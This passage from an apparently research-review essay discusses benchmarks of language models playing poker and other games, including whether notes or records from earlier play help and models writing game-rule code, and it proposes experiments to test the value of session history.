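| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 did hardly better against the near-equilibrium program than a player who always folds, but it won more against language models than the other two did. It reraised 57% of the dealer's opening raises, often with very weak hands. It had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so its overall profit came from large wins over a few of them.

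The two tests used different instructions and stack sizes, and only Game Arena gave the models a record of earlier hands. Grok 4 may have used that record to find its opponents' weaknesses, or it may simply have an aggressive style that some models handle badly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues didn't run the same matches without the record, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

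Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) seated 17 models at ten-player tables for games of 100 hands, partly to see how they would adapt. GPT-5.2 came first. The ratings depend on chip counts and when each model was eliminated, so they don't show whether reading the record of play helped.

### Notes from earlier sessions

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, compared models with and without notes from earlier play. In their seven-player games, each model keeps a notebook of up to 16,000 characters and may revise it after every hand. A session lasts 20 hands. For each of three models, the researchers ran ten pairs of sessions, with one session in each pair starting with the earlier notes and the other with an empty notebook.

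| Model | Change in chips per session with earlier notes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −43 |
| Kimi K2 | −109 |

Each player started each session with 1,000 chips. If the notes made no difference, changes at least this large would occur about one time in ten for each model, so the results are only suggestive. If the effects are real and about this size, 20 to 30 pairs of sessions per model would probably confirm them.

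Even then, the experiment would test only whether notes from earlier sessions help, not whether session history helps in general, because models that started with an empty notebook could still take notes during the session. The opponents' aliases were also fixed only within a session, so the earlier notes may have helped more with general lessons than with recognising particular players.

### Letting the model write the rules

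A language model can also write a program that chooses the moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tried this on five games with perfect information and five with imperfect information. Four of the ten were new games that could not have been in the model's training data.

The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the written rules and records of five games between random players. It then writes code that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move and works out the score. The system checks this code against the recorded games and returns any errors for the model to fix. During play, a search program uses the finished code to simulate 1,000 possible continuations before each move.

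Games with hidden information need one more piece of code, which proposes hidden cards and earlier actions that fit what a player has seen. The search then simulates play from these guesses.

The model learned the rules of all five perfect-information games. It also learned Leduc hold'em almost perfectly, needing fewer than five requests on average. Gin rummy, whose scoring has many steps, was much harder. After 500 requests, the model's code predicted only about three quarters of the test moves correctly, and its guesses about hidden cards passed only about half the checks.

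The resulting programs beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five perfect-information games when it chose its own moves. They beat or matched it in four of the five other games, though Gemini's poor results at gin rummy were partly due to frequent forfeits. Gemini had also written the programs' code, so it clearly had more information about these games than it used when choosing moves itself.

The method works for both kinds of game, but when information is hidden, its checks confirm only that the proposed cards are possible, not that they come up in the right proportions. In Kuhn's game, code that proposed jacks as often as kings after a bet would make a second player with a queen call every time, just as badly chosen practice hands can. Getting the proportions right requires knowing or assuming how the opponent plays, which the rules don't specify.

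In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write complete poker programs for a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's program won. Such programs can use session history if the model writes code to track it, as some did in experiments by Hennes and colleagues.

### Switching the record on and off

Researchers could test whether a general reasoner benefits from session history by having the same model play long sessions with and without the record. Murgoci and colleagues made this comparison with AlphaExploitem, but only in very small games. The opponents should again range from players with fixed biases to players who adapt, and cards should stay hidden after a fold, unlike in Game Arena.

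A third version of each match should give the model a record of a different opponent. This version would separate learning about the opponent from any change in play caused by the extra text alone. The researchers should also report results for early and late hands separately, since a model that learns should improve during the session.

Such a test would be affordable, at about $16,000 plus the cost of processing the longer records. If the opponents are programs with known strategies, AIVAT can remove much of the luck from the results. Based on GPT-5.4's results against GTO Wizard AI, measuring the difference to within 5 bb/100 would take about 21,000 hands with the record and 21,000 without, at 38 cents per hand.

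The same experiment in chess would give the model its opponent's earlier games in one version and withhold them in the other. Game Arena's chess models are given only the moves of the current game, so its results can't show whether earlier games would help. If the opponent's record greatly improved results at poker but barely changed them at chess, the distinction between games with and without hidden information would still matter for general reasoners. If the record helped about equally in both, the players' habits would matter more than whether the game hides information.
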